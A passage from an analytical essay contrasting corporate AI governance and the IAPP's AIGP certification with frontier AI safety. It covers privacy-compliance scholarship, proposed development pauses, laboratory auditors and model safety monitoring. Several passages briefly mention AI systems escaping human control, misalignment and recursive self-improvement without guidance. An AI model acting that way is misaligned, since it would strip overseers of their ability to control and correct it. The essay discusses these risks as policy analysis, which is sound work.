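Suppose a lawsuit would cost the company $5 million. If applicants rarely find out about the bias, the company might expect one suit every 50 years, a risk of $100,000 a year. If it published its rejection rates by ethnic group, it might expect one every five years, a risk of $1 million a year. The measured risk would be ten times higher, even though the tool would reject the same people and the unfairness would be easier to correct. A company that managed only this number would have a reason to hide the bias from applicants.

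Gallaher anticipates part of this objection, saying that committees should understand both the harm to people and the cost to the company, and suggesting that the tool be deployed with monitoring and safeguards in proportion to both. But the formula counts harm to applicants only if it causes the company a loss. An analyst could add that harm by putting a price on each unfair rejection, but the result would then depend on the kind of judgment that FAIR is supposed to reduce. The AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights also concerns the people affected, so the company's legal exposure can't substitute for it. FAIR could be a useful supplement to what the AIGP teaches, but a poor replacement for it.

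Gallaher also accuses the IAPP of breaking the principles it teaches. Gallaher argues that the exam favors lawyers over engineers, and that candidates who fail don't learn which answers were wrong, have no meaningful way to appeal, and must pay to try again. These claims come from one candidate, who co-chairs the Atlanta chapter of the organization that promotes the rival method. Readers could check the claim about lawyers if the IAPP published pass rates by professional background.

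The IAPP doesn't appear to have replied to Gallaher publicly, but its FAQ covers some of the same complaints. The IAPP keeps exam questions secret so that they don't circulate among future candidates. It tells candidates who fail their percentage of correct answers in each part of the syllabus and gives them a discount on the next attempt, and there is a form for appeals. It sets the pass mark after a trial period and a statistical analysis, which a board of experts then reviews. These practices are ordinary for a professional exam, but they don't resolve the complaint that some of the "best" answers are matters of opinion. A statistical analysis can show that strong candidates tend to choose an answer, but not that the answer is good advice.

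### Whether privacy work changes what companies do

Gallaher worries that certified people will hold up too many projects. Scholars of the privacy profession, by contrast, have debated whether its members hold up much at all. Their debate was not about AIGG or the AIGP, but it matters here because AI governance borrows so many of privacy's methods.

The optimistic case begins with *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan. Critics had called US privacy law weak and incomplete, and Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed about the law as written. To learn what companies did in practice, they interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders in the field. Many of these officers said they went beyond following rules and tried to work out what customers would expect and build it into new products. Vague law combined with the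 threat of enforcement seems to have helped them, because executives needed someone to tell them what regulators and customers might object to.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. Mulligan presented it to privacy professionals and told them that the debates about written law had "missed you", according to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*. IAPP members can claim renewal credits for the talk.

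Ari Waldman, a law professor, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), which asks why privacy seems to be in more danger than ever when privacy laws seem stronger than ever. Waldman's answer is that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections" (quoted in Axios, *The privacy smokescreen*, 2019). The symbols include privacy policies, impact assessments, training, audits and paper trails. A company can produce all of them while it goes on collecting the same data, and point to them as proof that it follows the law. According to the paper's abstract, the evidence included interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives, as well as product demonstrations and webinars.

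Waldman doesn't blame the privacy staff, saying in an interview on the TeachPrivacy blog that most of them care about privacy but work inside corporate structures that "co-opt them". On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, a review of Waldman's later book describes how technology companies limit these employees' influence and turn their work toward the company's own use of data. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman adds that people have become so used to internal procedures that they now assume these procedures are what privacy law naturally is.

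The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because they studied different people. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed senior officers with a reputation for doing the job well, who were partly describing their own success. Those interviews are better evidence of what a strong privacy office can achieve than of what the average one does. Waldman also spoke to the engineers who build the products. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2017) accepts that empowered privacy chiefs were pushing their companies to take privacy seriously, but argues that they can't embed it in everyday practice on their own. So a company may have a sincere and influential privacy chief and still release products that the chief's policies barely affected.

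Several of the items on Waldman's list, such as impact assessments and policies, are also standard tools of AI governance. An impact assessment of the applicant-ranking tool might identify possible ethnic bias and record that a recruiter will look at every rejection. If the recruiter has 400 rejections to review in an afternoon and never reverses one, applicants have no protection even though the company's file is complete. The same assessment could work well if someone checked how often recruiters overruled the software and had the authority to switch it off. The AIGP can teach people to ask for that check, but only their employer can give them the authority to switch the software off.

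## How corporate risk management differs from frontier AI safety

An AIGP holder and a policy researcher at an AI laboratory could both say they work in "AI governance" and share almost no tasks. The IAPP uses the term to mean corporate AI governance. The researcher's meaning comes from people who worry about what far more capable AI could do to the world, and who were using the term years before the IAPP opened its AI Governance Center.

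*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defines the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". To motivate this work, Dafoe imagines a leading laboratory that expects, with a big push, to develop superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to build them safely. The governance problem is to work out beforehand what the laboratory and governments should do, and how to keep companies and countries from racing each other. The catastrophes Dafoe has in mind include war between great powers, entrenched totalitarian rule, and AI that is not aligned with human values.

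Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is one of the people Dafoe thanked for comments and related work. Eight years later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for this kind of problem. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, summarized its five parts for the association's readers in *A view from DC*:

- Developers assess risks while they train a model and use it internally, not only before release.
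- The government or licensed testers test the model and can block it.
- Independent evaluators work inside the company.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors.
- The pace of development depends on how capable the models have become.

The waiting period is there to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

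| | Corporate AI governance | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risk counts | The organization and the people its AI affects | The public, including people who never use the product |
| Which harms come first | Discrimination, misuse of data, legal penalties | Loss of control, major cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| What people govern | A use of AI | The development of a model |
| Who acts | Companies that sell, buy or use AI, and their regulators | A few developers, outside evaluators and governments |
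| What counts as evidence | Inventories, impact assessments, approvals, logs | Tests of dangerous abilities, security reviews, published risk reports |

Corporate risk management and frontier AI safety both deal with risks to people outside the company. Dafoe describes catastrophic risks as negative externalities, meaning that they fall on people other than those who create them. The same is true of a biased hiring tool. The difference in scale matters because a company can lose no more than it owns, however large the harm it causes.

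Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a delay that would cost it $5 billion and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $50 trillion of damage. In expectation, the delay saves the world $50 billion. But the company can lose no more than its $1 trillion value, so the delay saves it at most $1 billion, and its risk managers would advise against the delay even if they got every number right. This is a strong reason to involve governments and outside testers. Dafoe gives a related reason to concentrate on extreme risks, which is that markets are often less likely to address them, but adds that they need not be the most likely or most important risks.

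People on the frontier side also disagree about how much careful management can achieve. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and wants a pause as soon as possible to buy time for an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view a theory of "operational excellence" and considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Corporate AI governance also assumes that competent staff with good procedures can reduce a risk to an acceptable level, so in this respect Amodei is closer to the IAPP's members than some other frontier safety writers are.

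### A hiring tool and a training run

Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses software to rank job applicants has to follow the supplier's instructions, have trained people oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. It also has to watch for problems and report serious incidents. The deadline for the high-risk rules had not yet arrived in December 2026, but the rules were already affecting how European and multinational companies design and use AI, according to Casovan.

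An AIGP holder could organize most of the buyer's work. Ivan Houlihan of IDA Ireland, the country's investment agency, attended the IAPP's Seattle conference and was particularly interested in its discussions of suppliers. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, he points out that suppliers keep adding AI features to software a company already has, so an assessment made before a feature existed may be of little use in judging its risks.

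The certificate holder would probably need a data scientist to run a bias test, but the company can also compare rejection rates after the first thousand applicants. If the tool is biased, the company can switch it off and reconsider the rejected applicants.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

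Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. The company may not want to accept limits that its competitors don't face, which is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic above.

An AIGP holder at a laboratory would still have useful work to do. Somebody has to record who made the decision and why, arrange contracts with outside evaluators, and check that the company keeps its published promises. This paperwork is growing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a system card for each frontier model with an evaluation of its abilities and risks. California and New York law already require these. Anthropic would add regular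 reports on the developer's overall risk.

But the decision whether to train the model depends on technical questions, such as whether a well-equipped thief could get the weights, whether the tests reveal everything the current model can do, and whether an alignment method that worked on this model will work on a much stronger one. The AIGP covers how to manage a model's development, but it doesn't make a lawyer a specialist in these subjects. A laboratory also has no equivalent of checking the first thousand applicants, because it has to judge the risk of a catastrophe without having seen one.

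### The argument over priorities

In December 2026, Casovan cited Amodei's statement that AI's risks depend on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and added that the people who "purchase, use and govern these systems" also shape how AI develops in workplaces and society. The same article reports on a panel at the IAPP's Europe Congress in Brussels. Participants agreed that both catastrophic risks and high-risk uses need attention, but there was concern that fear of catastrophe can overshadow current problems with AI adoption.

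There is a good case for Casovan's view, because a company that uses an AI agent decides what the agent can reach. If the agent can read customer records but not change them, a fault in its training can't lead it to delete them. Houlihan recommends defining an agent's permissions and making sure someone has the authority and ability to stop it. These controls help whether the fault is an ordinary software error or the misalignment that frontier researchers worry about.

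Customers may also influence developers. Amodei writes that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. A large buyer that insists on seeing independent test results could therefore do some good outside its own organization. Most organizations will never train a frontier model, but they can apply this kind of pressure as customers.

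Dafoe's and Amodei's arguments imply a reply, though neither was writing about the IAPP. A customer can start a review only when there is something to buy. Before a model's release, someone could steal its weights, or the developer could lose control of it while using it for internal research. No customer would have had a chance to object, and the people harmed might never have used the product. Even if a worried buyer chooses another supplier, the first one can still train its next model.

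This matters more as models do more of the AI research themselves. Zweifel-Keegan cites a November 2026 report in which METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, concluded that it could not rule out "drastic AI R&D acceleration in the next couple of years" from public evidence. METR uses the phrase to mean that abilities improve too quickly for people to understand and react to the catastrophic risks of new systems. In that situation, a company that assesses a product only when it buys it and when the supplier announces a change would act far too late.

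The reply is convincing for harms that arise during development, but it does not refute Casovan's main point, because good rules for AI laboratories would not stop an employer from using a biased hiring tool. The two kinds of work mostly compete for attention, money and lawmakers' time.

It is harder to say whether attention to catastrophe really crowds out present problems. Casovan reports the concern without giving evidence for it, and the rest of the article suggests that ordinary AI governance was doing well in Europe. Speakers in Brussels discussed how to apply detailed technical standards for high-risk systems, whereas speakers a year earlier had given general introductions to the AI Act. The concern may fit Washington better. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that legislators were floating proposals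 amid growing fears that developers were losing control of frontier models.

### What was on the program in Dublin

Frontier risk took little attention away from other subjects at AIGG itself. Of nine talks and sessions from the Dublin conference in June 2026, none was mainly about frontier risk, five were mainly about compliance and four were mainly about something else. Frontier risk here means loss of control, misuse that could cause mass casualties, or the development of the most capable models, and compliance means law, enforcement or a company's AI program. These nine are only part of the program and not a random sample, so they give a rough measure.

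The IAPP's five compliance sessions covered much of the job the AIGP prepares people for. *The Holy Grail of AI Governance* showed how to assess and catalogue a company's uses of AI, and *AI Under Watch* surveyed enforcement around the world. In *High Stakes, Real Takes*, European data protection authorities discussed their work on AI. The other two were *EU AI Act Comprehensive*, a half-day workshop, and *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a session on how the two laws fit together.

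Of the remaining four, the opening talk was by a journalist who works on technology, media and democracy, and the closing talk was about intimacy between people and generative AI. RegHorizon's *Dialogue as infrastructure* describes a panel on the AI plans of the European Commission and the incoming Irish presidency of the EU Council.

The fourth, the IAPP's *Predicting the Next AI Disaster* (2026), came closest to frontier risk. Its panel was to debate which disaster might come next and grade each possibility by impact and likelihood. The examples were failures of data integrity, manipulation with deepfakes, systemic bias and misuse of infrastructure, which could be catastrophic if severe enough. But the organizers presented the disaster largely as a source of new rules. They wanted to know which event might shock governments into regulating AI, as the 2007–08 banking crisis did for finance,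 and how companies could position their compliance programs beforehand. The lineup did include some frontier expertise, as the IAPP first listed a lawyer from Anthropic and later Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute.

One version of the conference's speaker list, from before the IAPP added Strait, names 72 people. No job title on it mentions frontier safety or the testing of advanced models. A notice on an EU website lists the conference's topics as regulation and enforcement, risk assessment, ethics and bias, human-centric AI, and AI agents.

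This program is reasonable for people who mostly buy and use AI, and it predates the autumn's public argument about slowing AI development. But corporate risk management and frontier AI safety use the same words for different things, so someone who attends a session on "AI safety" may not learn what frontier researchers mean by it. Lawyers from OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at an IAPP congress session on AI safety regulation, *Like Day and Night* (2025). The session's description gave the range of safety risks as "from data breaches to mass surveillance", which leaves out loss of control.

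The IAPP's *Critical System Down* (2026), a session at the Brussels congress in November 2026, covered AI failures in aerospace, energy and financial infrastructure. The session description begins with the company's legal exposure, although such failures could kill people. A single failure could trigger reporting duties under the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's cybersecurity rules, each with its own timeline. Companies need to know this, but engineers trying to prevent the failure need different information.

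### Audits as common ground

The IAPP's publications have taken up frontier AI safety faster than its Dublin program has. Zweifel-Keegan's article of 4 December 2026 explained to privacy and compliance staff why recursive self-improvement is a problem for existing law. California's frontier law and the top tier of the EU's rules for general-purpose models treat a model as a finished object that someone can review at set points. Newer proposals address the speed of development. One bill in the House of Representatives, the RSI Safety Act, would require quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their research and how much people oversee it. Compliance departments are used to filing quarterly reports with government offices, but not on this subject.

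The two fields overlap most in AI assurance, the testing, auditing and certification that give outsiders grounds to trust claims about an AI system. Casovan discussed it in Brussels with panelists from Microsoft and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and thought the topic would have been less popular a few months earlier. Calls for evaluators inside frontier laboratories and bills requiring independent verification had since increased interest in it.

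The White House then announced deadlines for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the same date, they are to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and include no date by which the auditors must finish.

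Compliance-trained staff probably have the skills for part of such an audit. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards before release if the model scores above a set threshold. An auditor with an AIGP could check whether the test took place before release, who saw the result, whether anyone moved the threshold afterwards, and whether the safeguards were in place at release. These checks are valuable because companies under commercial pressure do break their own rules. Privacy auditors already do similar work.

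The same auditor could not tell whether the test was any good. The questions may have been too easy, a skilled user might have got much more out of the model than the testers did, or the safeguards might fail against someone who rephrases the request. Judging this takes machine-learning researchers, biologists and security specialists. Without them, an audit could find every document in order at a company whose model was dangerous. The audit would then be a symbol of compliance in Waldman's sense, with more at stake than in most privacy audits.

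Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is useful but makes AI auditing look more developed than it currently is. Accountants check a company's books against detailed standards that the company did not write, but the six developers are due to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards have to be in place.

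*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the White House agreement also needs rules for auditors, partly so that those who do the work properly aren't undercut by those who don't. The worry is realistic, since a firm that checks only the paperwork could charge much less than one that also pays specialists to test the models.
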